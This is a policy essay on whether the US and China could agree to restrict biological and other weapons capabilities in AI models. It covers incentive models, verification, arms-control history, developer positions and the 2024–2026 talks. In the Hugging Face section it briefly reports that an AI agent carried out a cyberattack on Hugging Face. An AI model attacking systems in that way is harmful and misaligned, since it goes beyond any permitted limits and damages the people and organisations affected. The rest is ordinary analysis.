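A serious version of the idea would still have some uses. SIPRI (2026) thinks AI could strengthen oversight of laboratories, export controls and reporting. But Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that software cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to. In an earlier CBW Events report, Guthrie also asks whether a shared system might leak classified information from its training data, and whether governments would trust its findings if nobody can see how it reached them.

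### The cost of a false alarm

On 20 August 1998, about two weeks after the bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, the United States fired cruise missiles at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. American officials said a soil sample from near the factory contained a precursor of the nerve agent VX, but they never showed publicly that the factory had made any. The accusation concerned a chemical, although Lewis, in the CEPA essay, describes the strike as a mistake about biological weapons. The strike destroyed the factory, which had supplied a large share of Sudan's medicines.

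False alarms would be a regular problem for an AI agreement because violations would be rare and would look much like legitimate work. Suppose inspectors check 200 laboratories and data centres a year, and one of them is hiding a forbidden model. Suppose also that the checks catch a real violation 90% of the time and wrongly flag 3% of innocent sites. Inspectors would raise about seven alarms a year, about six of them false. The agreement would not last long if each alarm led to sanctions.

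A treaty could require a second, more thorough check before anyone made a public accusation. That would reduce false alarms but also give a real violator time to delete the model.

### When restriction pays

Whether a state would keep the agreement depends largely on how much it loses by restricting its models and how much harm that prevents. Let *c* be a state's loss from restricting its models, including lost sales and slower research. Suppose there are two states, and each one that does not restrict its models causes harm *h* to both, because terrorists anywhere can use those models. A state's total loss is then *c* if it restricts its models, plus *h* for each state, including itself, that does not.

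A state that restricts its models loses *c* and avoids the harm *h* from those models, whatever its rival does. If *c* is less than *h*, each state should restrict its models even without an agreement. If *c* is more than 2*h*, each state would lose more by restricting than it could lose from both countries' models, so no agreement is worth having.

When the cost of restricting is between *h* and 2*h*, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 15 and a harm of 10, each loses 15 if both restrict and 20 if neither does, so both prefer the agreement to none. But each would lose only 10 if it let the other restrict alone.

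States deal with each other year after year, which makes cheating less attractive. If a state openly drops its restrictions and its rival permanently drops its own a year later, the first state saves 5 in the first year and loses 5 in every later year. Dropping the restrictions is worthwhile only for a government that cares less than half as much about each year as about the one before. A public release is easy to notice, so this kind of agreement could hold without much trust.

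But the assumption that each state's models add to the harm may be wrong. A terrorist needs only one good source, and in SecureBio's test one permissive model answered nearly as many dangerous questions as six did together. If one state's unrestricted models are enough to cause the whole harm *h*, a state that restricts alone takes on the burden of restriction and gains nothing.

| What the two states do | A state's loss if each source adds harm (*c* = 15, *h* = 10) | A state's loss if one source is enough (*c* = 6, *h* = 10) |
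|---|---|---|
| Both restrict | 15 | 6 |
| Only its rival restricts | 10 | 10 |
| Neither restricts | 20 | 10 |
| It restricts alone | 25 | 16 |

In the right-hand column, neither state gains by cheating if the other restricts, because it would lose 10 instead of 6. If the other does not restrict, a state loses 16 by restricting and 10 by not restricting. Each state will therefore restrict if it thinks the other probably will too. If *p* is the chance that the other restricts, restricting is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *c*/*h*, or 60% in this example.

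Sheehan's idea of restraint in parallel, in which each country acts for its own reasons, can still work if one country goes first. A state that expected its rival to do nothing would do nothing either. But if the United States requires safeguards and China can see that they work, China's best response is to require them too, and the United States can drop its own if China does not. An agreement would then mainly need to make each side's restrictions visible to the other, with little need for punishment.

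Countries outside the agreement reduce its value. If their models eventually cause half the harm anyway, restriction by both states prevents a loss of only 5 for each, which is less than the 6 each gives up by restricting.

Nobody has measured *c* or *h*, and governments could easily disagree about them. Suppose unrestricted models added a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a pandemic that would cost a country $10 trillion. The expected harm would be $10 billion a year, which would justify quite expensive safeguards. A government that put the chance at one in a million would expect only $10 million a year in harm and would spend little on them.

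### Keeping the capability in secret

So far the model covers only help to terrorists. Under the strongest promise, which would remove weapons capabilities from every model in the country, a state could also restrict its public models faithfully and secretly keep one for its own weapons programme. Let *g* be what the secret model is worth to that state, *P* what it loses if caught, and *d* the chance of getting caught. Compliance pays if

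*d* × *P* ≥ (1 − *d*) × *g*, or equivalently *d* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *P*).

If a state would gain as much from a secret model as it would lose from the penalty, the chance of detection must be at least 50% to deter it. If it would gain three times as much as it would lose, the chance must be at least 75%. Detection that reliable seems unachievable, because scientists could restore the missing knowledge within hours on 16 unmonitored chips. If the chance of detection were 5%, the penalty would have to be 19 times as large as the gain.

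A state that never intended to attack anyone might still cheat by keeping a banned model as insurance, because it would know that its rival could cheat just as easily. Each side would then have good reason to suspect the other.

This temptation largely disappears if states promise only to put safeguards on public models, or not to release models above a threshold. Both promises let governments keep any model in their own laboratories, so they would have no need to hide one and would probably comply more reliably.

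### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom limit their weapons because inspectors checking for cheating would also learn other things that a rival could use in a war or an arms race. Fear of secret cheating is not enough to explain the rarity, in their view, because a state could always calm that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

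In their model, an agreement requires monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but does not reveal so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. These conditions can conflict. If deterrence requires a 75% chance of detection, and the most intrusive inspections a government can safely accept give only a 40% chance, the two states cannot make a deal even if both would benefit from one.

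Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that both protected him and concealed weapons work. The United States was trying to overthrow the regime at the time, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and that conclusion contributed to the invasion in 2003.

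The great powers had a similar problem between the world wars. They limited large warships by treaty because battleships took years to build and spies could see the work. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, partly because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Inspectors might have detected this, but Britain did not want them to find out how low its military stocks were.

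AI models are much more like aircraft than battleships in this respect. Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worst when the forbidden item is small, quick to produce, easily confused with civilian goods and close to other secrets. A model fine-tuned for weapons work fits this description almost perfectly. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, makes the related point that working out everything an algorithm can do is much harder than counting missiles.

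Their theory may even be too optimistic about AI. They assume that inspectors with enough access would always catch a cheat, and that evidence of cheating is never wrong. Inspectors might not find a hidden model however much access they had, and they would sometimes accuse an innocent laboratory.

But the same theory suggests which agreements could work. States can agree without inspections when each can watch the other from outside, and anyone can test a public model from outside. Where states need inspections, they can limit what the inspectors see. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on medium-range missiles, but later concluded that it could not accept them itself. The treaty it signed in 1987 gave inspectors much narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing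 the design of the permitted ones. A sealed computer that reports only whether a model passed a test would limit what inspectors learn in the same way.

Coe and Vaynman also note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden weapon matters less when both sides already have a hundred. The same reasoning supports letting each state declare a few exempt models for defence research. A secret model would add little to the declared ones, so a state would gain less by hiding it. The exemption would make the agreement less strict, but states might be more likely to comply with it.

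### Suspicion between rivals

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative essay, Paxton worries more about how each country interprets the other's intentions than about what either can do. American politicians and company leaders say that AI may become powerful enough to end humanity, and also that the United States should stay ahead and lock China out of the benefits. Paxton thinks Chinese leaders could reasonably take this as a threat, whatever reassurances they get. Suspicion in one area also tends to spread to others, so competition over chips could make Chinese leaders more inclined to believe that the United States wanted biological weapons, and perhaps to prepare for that.

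This is speculation about Chinese leaders, and Paxton offers no evidence that any of them has drawn this conclusion. But American officials made a similar mistake about Iraq when they misread the regime's fear for its own safety. Such a mistake is plausible enough that an agreement should avoid giving states new reasons for suspicion, such as unexplained military exemptions.

It would also help if both governments wanted an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that this has to come before any discussion of enforcement. Lewis sets three conditions for an agreement on AI: the parties must see the same threat, agree that they need to act on it, and accept that more participants make a deal harder to reach.

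Lewis cites the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as a shared threat that frightened both superpowers into negotiating. Washington and Moscow signed two agreements within a year. But Coe and Vaynman point out that talks on freezing the number of missiles failed in 1964, when memory of the crisis was still fresh. Similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made missile silos much easier to count. Fear may have led the two sides to negotiate, but they also needed a way to check compliance. The biological convention is an exception, since the superpowers agreed to it without a biological crisis or any way to check.

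Lewis thinks that China and Russia do not meet the second condition, but made this judgement before the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026. In Lewis's view, China worries about AI as a weapon but believes it can manage the danger without pausing development. That belief would rule out a general slowdown, but not filters on dangerous biology, which hardly slow development.

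The Biological Weapons Convention offers evidence for the third condition. Its working group decides by consensus, and according to Guthrie, most members broadly supported the draft while Iran and Russia raised objections. A first agreement between two countries would be easier to reach, but it would not cover developers in other countries, who could undo much of its effect.

Lewis also suspects that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. That is possible, but seeking an advantage does not by itself ruin an agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful treaties have usually served several purposes, including advantage for one side. Some American supporters of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, wanted disarmament, while others wanted stability or an edge over the Soviet Union. Whether China kept an agreement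 would depend on whether it still gained from it after signing, and it could still gain from a limit on help for terrorists.

### Talks combined with pressure

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, also expects little good faith from Beijing. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* describes the only official talks on AI safety under Biden, in 2024. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. He concludes that China treats such talks as a way to get technology and will not accept limits while it thinks it can catch up.

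Sullivan, then McGuire's superior, remembers the meeting more favorably. It produced no significant results, but both sides identified risks that needed more work. Later that year they agreed on a simple statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Even that took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere and China would have to break with Russia to accept it. Sullivan takes the statement as evidence that the two countries can manage risks together. McGuire thinks it proves little about harder agreements, because no other military use of AI would be so easy to give up.

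McGuire proposes combining narrow talks on safety with much tighter export controls. This could extend the American lead, which McGuire puts at eight months, to between 18 and 24 months. McGuire argues that China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would comply with an agreement because it would expect a stronger rival to catch and punish any cheating. The alternatives McGuire considers are helping China catch up and hoping for the best, or waiting for a disaster that changes the Chinese government's mind.

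The plan has some logic, because a country that is losing a race may well want to limit it, and China is short of advanced chips. McGuire says it would make only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. But pressure could also make restrictions harder for China to accept, because a country that is behind has more to lose by giving anything up. If Paxton is right about suspicion, a campaign to hold China back would also make American promises about biological weapons less believable. The American lead may also be hard to widen, and by Raschka's different measure it was only about three months in December 2026.

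McGuire's argument is also mainly about agreements that would stop China from catching up. A rule that public models must refuse to help with pathogens would barely slow China down, and China might accept it without any pressure. McGuire's doubts are more convincing for a ban on releasing strong models without first removing the dangerous knowledge, which would hold China back more because several leading Chinese companies compete by publishing their models' weights.

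### A common fear of terrorists

The usual reply to this pessimism is that terrorists threaten both countries. Sullivan says they might use AI to build, among other things, biological weapons that evade detection or treatment. McGuire agrees that such a weapon could be catastrophic for both, and that dealing with the danger will require cooperation in the long run. In a YouGov poll commissioned by NTI and ReThink Media, 85% of registered American voters supported working with China to reduce the risks of AI.

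States that face the same danger may not give it the same priority. McGuire says the Chinese government worries more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists using chatbots, and American policy suggests that Washington often has similar priorities. Terrorists have rarely used biological weapons, so a government can fear such an attack and still judge the yearly risk too low to justify much spending.

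Even so, the fear matters in the incentive model because it makes *h* large for both states. If one careless developer is enough to arm an attacker, each government has reason to want the other's safeguards to work and little reason to undermine them. Each can check the other's safeguards by testing its public models, which reveals few secrets. States could therefore probably keep such an agreement most of the time, even if they disliked each other a good deal. The same fear would not persuade a government to give up the models in its own weapons laboratories, since terrorists cannot use those unless somebody steals or leaks them.

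## Where do model developers stand?

Governments would sign an agreement on weapons capabilities, but companies would mostly have to carry it out, because they train the models, run the filters and decide what to release. Many developers already limit the help their models give with weapons, and some want their own governments to make such limits compulsory. A developer could support such limits at home and still oppose an agreement with a rival state such as China.

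Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the UN Security Council in September 2026 to back an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which goes further than filters and domestic law. He had been much more doubtful about cooperation between states at the start of the year.

### Amodei's essays

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, explains why biology worries him most. He argues that the few people who could start a plague tend to have a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while most people who want to kill at random lack the skill. A model that could guide an untrained person through weeks of difficult work would give these people the skill.

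Amodei thinks the best objection, which he rarely hears, is that potential attackers may not want to use biological weapons. Making one could take months of patience, and attackers might infect themselves and could not easily choose their victims. He considers this flimsy protection, because some terrorists do prepare patiently and it would take only one person with the motive.

The essay says that, by Anthropic's measurements, models in mid-2025 perhaps doubled or tripled the chance of success in several relevant areas. The Boston trial, which used models from the same period, produced a lower best estimate of 1.4 times, with a range that included a doubling but not a tripling.

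Filters against biological misuse account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. A competitor that drops its filters saves that money, so Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears a prisoner's dilemma between companies and expects that governments will have to step in. He also supports compulsory screening of DNA orders, in addition to safeguards on models. He cites a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu.

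He calls himself "generally a skeptic" about agreements between states. He writes that biological weapons might be an exception, because treaties already ban their development and "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks".

By June, Amodei was concentrating on domestic law and cooperation among allies. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for US rules modelled on aircraft safety. Outside testers would check the largest models for four dangers, including biological weapons, and the government could block a release. The essay also proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. Less friendly countries, including China, could join later by meeting standards the coalition had set. The essay does not propose a deal in which each side restrains itself because the other does.

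Amodei came closer to proposing such a deal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He had become convinced that AI was improving too fast, partly because it was helping to build its own successors. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democracies coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and that they "attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent this is possible". He added that they should take the difficulty of verification seriously. The plan addresses the speed of AI progress in general, and weapons are only one reason for it.

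*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile commentary, quotes Amodei's condition that any American slowdown be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. If American companies slowed down by more than this lead, Amodei argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead and could come to dominate democracies militarily.

The day after the essay appeared, Amodei told CBS that bioterrorism is in no government's interest and that Americans should therefore talk to the Chinese. Fox News' *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War* (2026) quotes him comparing such talks to those in which Washington and Moscow agreed they had too many nuclear missiles. He described himself as generally hawkish on China. According to Shultz, he also thought the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make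 bioterrorism weapons.

In the same answer, Amodei moved from bioterrorism to a speed limit on AI development. A government can refuse to help terrorists and still build AI as fast as it likes, whereas a speed limit would affect its whole economy and its armed forces. Agreement on bioterrorism is therefore weak evidence that the two countries could agree on a speed limit.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) restates the international step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In a footnote, he praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. His other proposals mainly concern American law. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, notes that Amodei says little about international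 coordination, and takes this to mean that he thinks a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks a deal with China is probably necessary, because making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead.

### The Security Council meeting

Amodei made his most specific request between the two *Pace the Frontier* essays. France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI for 23 September, during the General Assembly. According to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), it was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

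The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, warned Council members that no country could contain these risks alone. Amodei, speaking by video, called AI the most important issue in global security. He described two main dangers, misuse by people such as bioterrorists and loss of control over AI itself, and argued that the Council should address both rather than leave them only to economic or technology ministries.

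Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists his three proposals:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- systems for evaluation and verification, so that states could assess what frontier models can do and check each other's commitments
- common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying other countries of incidents that matter to global security

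The ban, which made the headlines, would add the least as reported. It concerns how people use AI, not what models can do, so it resembles the weakest of the four promises states might make, and the Biological Weapons Convention already contains most of that promise. It also covers only biological weapons, whereas Anthropic's rules for Claude forbid help with chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons too.

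The proposals on verification and testing have more to offer. States that shared a test of whether models give dangerous help with biology could later agree not to allow the release of models that failed it. Amodei's second proposal implies inspectors, which the Biological Weapons Convention has never had. But the reported proposals include no consequence for failing a test, so governments could adopt all three and still let their companies release any model they wanted.

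Amodei also told the Council that Claude had found a system of enzymes that might be useful for editing genes, which Anthropic had announced the same day. He called the finding preliminary. A company that hopes to sell this kind of ability to biologists has an obvious reason to prefer rules about use and safeguards to a promise to remove biological knowledge from every model.

### OpenAI and the other Western developers

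Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Council for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how dangerous they are. He also asked for a fast system for reporting incidents and secure channels for governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators to share warnings. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes his appeal for cooperation between countries "who compete and don't always like each other very much".

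Altman's standards overlap with Amodei's third proposal, and any agreement on release thresholds would need similar standards. But a country could measure its models in the agreed way without restricting them. In Xinhua's account, Altman did not ask for a ban on weapons uses or any other reciprocal restriction.

Several other company heads have supported slowing down. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, which profits from the race, had opposed slowing down two days before the essay appeared. The four who responded favourably should not be counted as supporters of an agreement on weapons capabilities, because someone could reasonably want a slowdown without such an agreement, or the reverse.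 A slowdown restrains all progress for a while, whereas an agreement on weapons would permanently restrict one kind of help and let other progress continue.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. They signed for themselves, not for their employers, and the letter is about AI that builds AI, not about weapons.

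Most of the large developers have made voluntary promises that bear on weapons. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to decide what level of severe risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model they could not keep below that level. The companies included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. In a statement on the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, Anthropic welcomed such commitments but argued that governments also needed to enforce openness about companies' safety plans and help to measure CBRN risks.

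These promises have not led to similar safeguards. Anthropic and Mistral both signed, but in SecureBio's test Anthropic's model refused nearly all the dangerous biology questions and Mistral's models refused very few. Both companies may still have kept their promises, because each signatory sets its own limit, and a company that considers its model too weak to be dangerous need not make it refuse much. A reciprocal agreement would have to replace these separate limits with a shared one.

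### Chinese developers

The executives who spoke at the Security Council meeting came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, all American companies, so the Council heard from companies on only one side of the proposed bargain. Reporters from Xinhua, China's state news agency, mention no Chinese developer at the meeting, and they probably would have if one had been there.

Chinese companies have nevertheless accepted some restraint. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. Moonshot has since cut hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. Both companies gave up something commercially useful without waiting for an American rival to do the same. No similar measures are known for biology, where they would matter more for this agreement.

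A post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, suggests one reason why an American proposal might meet resistance. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates the post, which spread widely in September. Liu fears a future in which a few technology companies control the best AI and everyone else makes do with weak versions. Liu wants the most advanced models to be open and cheap, does not trust OpenAI or Anthropic to provide them, and especially opposes Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI.

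Liu was giving a personal view, not DeepSeek's policy, and the post is about power and jobs rather than weapons. But many people who build open models may share the distrust, and they are the people who would be asked to filter their training data. Liu also regrets that AI is taking over work that took years to master, but keeps building it because other companies would continue anyway. Developers who keep building for that reason might welcome a reciprocal agreement, since it would bind their competitors too.

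### Hugging Face and the concentration of capability

Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, made a similar case to the Security Council from the American side. Delangue considers the unequal distribution of powerful AI a greater danger than the technology itself, and the greatest danger overall. Attackers may have better AI than defenders, and a few companies and countries may have far more of it than the rest. Delangue therefore called for more open-source AI, to spread both capabilities and control.

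Delangue used the cyberattack that an AI agent carried out on Hugging Face in July to argue that companies should not keep ever more capable systems entirely private. Delangue suggested requiring companies to share complete records of what their agents did, so that others could learn to defend themselves, and warned the Council against basing decisions on frightening stories about AI.

A rule about sharing records is compatible with an agreement on weapons, but restrictions on access conflict with Delangue's position. He objects to a small number of companies and governments holding abilities that nobody else has, which would happen if states removed dangerous biology from public models and reserved the full versions for vetted scientists.

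The remedy works poorly in biology, however. As Amodei argues in the January essay, a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to organise detection, treatment and vaccination for very many people. If everyone gets the same model on the same day, an attacker can use it immediately but defenders need months, so equal access would leave the more important inequality, between attackers and defenders, in place.

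Delangue's argument about who decides is stronger. An agreement could reduce the problem by giving scientists in many countries a fair chance of approval and by letting people other than the leading developers set the criteria. Hugging Face also has a business interest in the outcome, because it hosts open models.

### Seeking a deal while withholding chips

Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety and also wants to limit its access to computing power. He has called for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on the unauthorised use of American models' outputs to train Chinese models. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies three chip bills that Amodei supports. In an essay about two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and that their main task is to avoid squandering it by helping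 the Chinese Communist Party catch up.

Critics think these aims conflict. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any agreement to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib would also threaten to restrict trade, but to get a mutual deal. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei never explains what a Chinese lead would consist of or how it would lead to military domination. An overwhelming American lead could also push China to act early. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan, or try to disrupt American AI, before the advantage became lasting.

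Amodei's language about China may also make an agreement harder to reach. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter by a freelance policy adviser, argues that nobody should expect China to negotiate after Amodei has called it authoritarian and a grave danger. The letter cites research in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. That finding is about the public, not Chinese officials, who have negotiated with people who said worse. But an American president would need some public support for a deal.

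The Cold War is a partial answer to these critics because it shows that rivals can sign agreements while one is trying to hold the other back. The United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc for decades, and in that time they agreed with Moscow to ban biological weapons and limit nuclear missiles.

How much the aims conflict depends on what the agreement covers. Salib's objection applies to a general slowdown, which would keep the two countries in their current order, but hardly to a rule that public models must not help anyone make a pathogen. Chinese leaders could accept such a rule without admitting anything about their chips.

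American export controls on chips make promises that need inspections considerably harder to agree on, but make little difference to those that states can check by testing public models. If an agreement required a register of AI chips, like the one in the MIRI draft, inspectors counting chips in a Chinese data centre to check for hidden training would also find any that had arrived in breach of the export controls, and could trace them by serial number to their suppliers. The American government would badly want that information, and the Chinese government would have a strong reason to keep the inspectors out.

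Anthropic's emphasis on domestic law is also a problem, because American restrictions achieve little if a Chinese company publishes the weights of a comparable model a few months later. Amodei's own account of the danger therefore supports an agreement with China on biological weapons more strongly than his brief mention of it in November suggests.

### The charge of self-interest

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning and would keep its lead if it persuaded everyone to slow down. When Karpf was writing, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had just made a profit for two quarters in a row. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale, and that outside evaluators are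 much weaker than bank supervisors, who have the power of the state behind them.

Amodei acknowledges that his support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Anthropic would benefit commercially from common rules, because it already pays for filters and a law requiring them everywhere would end the saving that less careful competitors make by going without. Ending that saving is also the purpose of the rule, since otherwise the careful company loses money and the dangerous help remains available elsewhere.

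Anthropic's (2026) *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, proposes domestic legislation covering biological weapons, but not chemical or nuclear ones. It would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. Start-ups would be exempt, which suggests that Anthropic's main aim is not to keep newcomers out.

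Other parts of the plan also count against the charge. Companies that want protection from regulation often ask for a weak national law that overrides stricter local ones, or for immunity from lawsuits if they comply. Anthropic would let American states keep their own laws unless the national law was at least as strong as the company's strongest proposals, and would not treat compliance as a defence in court. Mowshowitz, often a critic of the company, strongly agrees with Amodei on both points. The framework addresses part of Karpf's complaint about evaluators with fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue, and it would let a government agency seek a ban on further releases.

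One provision favours Anthropic's business model. Regulators would judge a model's risk as offered to users, including its safeguards. This suits companies that keep their weights private, because companies that publish their weights cannot rely on filters. The difference in risk is real, but the rule would also burden several of Anthropic's most important competitors, many of them Chinese.

The exemption for smaller developers also has a drawback. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, a third of the amount at which Anthropic's proposed rules would apply, and its successor DeepSeek-V3.1 answered nearly all the dangerous questions in SecureBio's test. If the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold a year, in two years a developer could match a model trained today at the limit with about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. Anthropic recognises the problem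 and suggests that a limit based on capabilities may have to replace the computing limit. That would close the gap, but it would also cover the small companies, and exempting them is the best reply to the charge that the rules protect incumbents.

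## How far have governments gone?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to the US government, to keep humans involved in military decisions. The published accounts of their meetings report no commitment about models that could help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Both governments recognise this danger in their own policies, and have made more progress on domestic rules and tests than on diplomacy.

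### The talks since 2024

| Meeting | What the governments announced | CBRN capabilities in models |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views on AI risks | Possibly discussed, not mentioned publicly |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Absent |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A dialogue and, according to Washington, a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | Implied at most |
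| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents and a date for the dialogue | Absent |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human control of AI, which each side described differently | Absent |

Both countries had already signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which they, 26 other countries and the EU said they were especially concerned about the risks of frontier AI in biotechnology and cybersecurity. The declaration did not commit anyone to restricting a model.

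The Geneva meeting was the first between the two governments on AI. Neither government's public summary mentioned weapons. They may well have come up, though, because the Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks.

The following week, at a summit in Seoul, the United States and 26 other countries agreed in a statement that a model would pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The signatories, which did not include China, promised to work on thresholds for such risks.

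The US and Chinese governments came closest to addressing weapons capabilities in AI models when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models. Anthropic's Mythos had just exposed serious flaws in widely used software, so Bessent may have been thinking mainly of hacking.

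China confirmed only that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue, according to a Foreign Ministry spokesman in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of May, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, also described something weaker than a protocol. He said the two sides had agreed to keep discussing whether to set guardrails together (Mitchell, *Hegseth*, 2026).

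A serious protocol against misuse by terrorists would have to deal with published weights, because anyone can download them. It would therefore affect several leading Chinese companies much more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which may be one reason Beijing did not mention it.

### The Washington summit and the incident channel

AI next came up on 20 September 2026 at trade talks in New York between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives no details. Four days later, just before receiving Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", meaning the Department of Justice (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). Xi said in his opening remarks that AI must always remain "under human control" (ABC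 News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)), which does not fit Trump's account very well.

The summit produced a communication channel for AI incidents and a plan to hold the dialogue in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that both governments confirmed this. They also agreed that Iran should not develop nuclear weapons. The reported outcomes do not mention AI models that might help others develop them, or Bessent's protocol from May.

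An incident channel could still be useful for weapons risks. If thieves stole the weights of a model with strong biological capabilities from one country, the other could watch for them and warn its DNA suppliers. But the country that lost the model would have to admit the theft to a rival, and it would need to know which incidents it had agreed to report. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

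GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) suggests a helpful definition of critical incidents, which would cover the theft of model weights and the failure of biological safeguards. Developers would report these incidents within about 72 hours. Theft is reasonably clear-cut, but users get past filters all the time, so the two governments would have to limit reports of safeguard failures to those that gave somebody substantial help.

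### The November dialogue and Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said the two sides would use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not single out biological, chemical or nuclear risks. Testing before release is still the most relevant item on any agenda so far, because a ban on releasing dangerous models would depend on tests that both countries accepted.

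It is unclear whether the dialogue has met. It was still pending on 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Bessent did not mention a session in his reported remarks afterwards.

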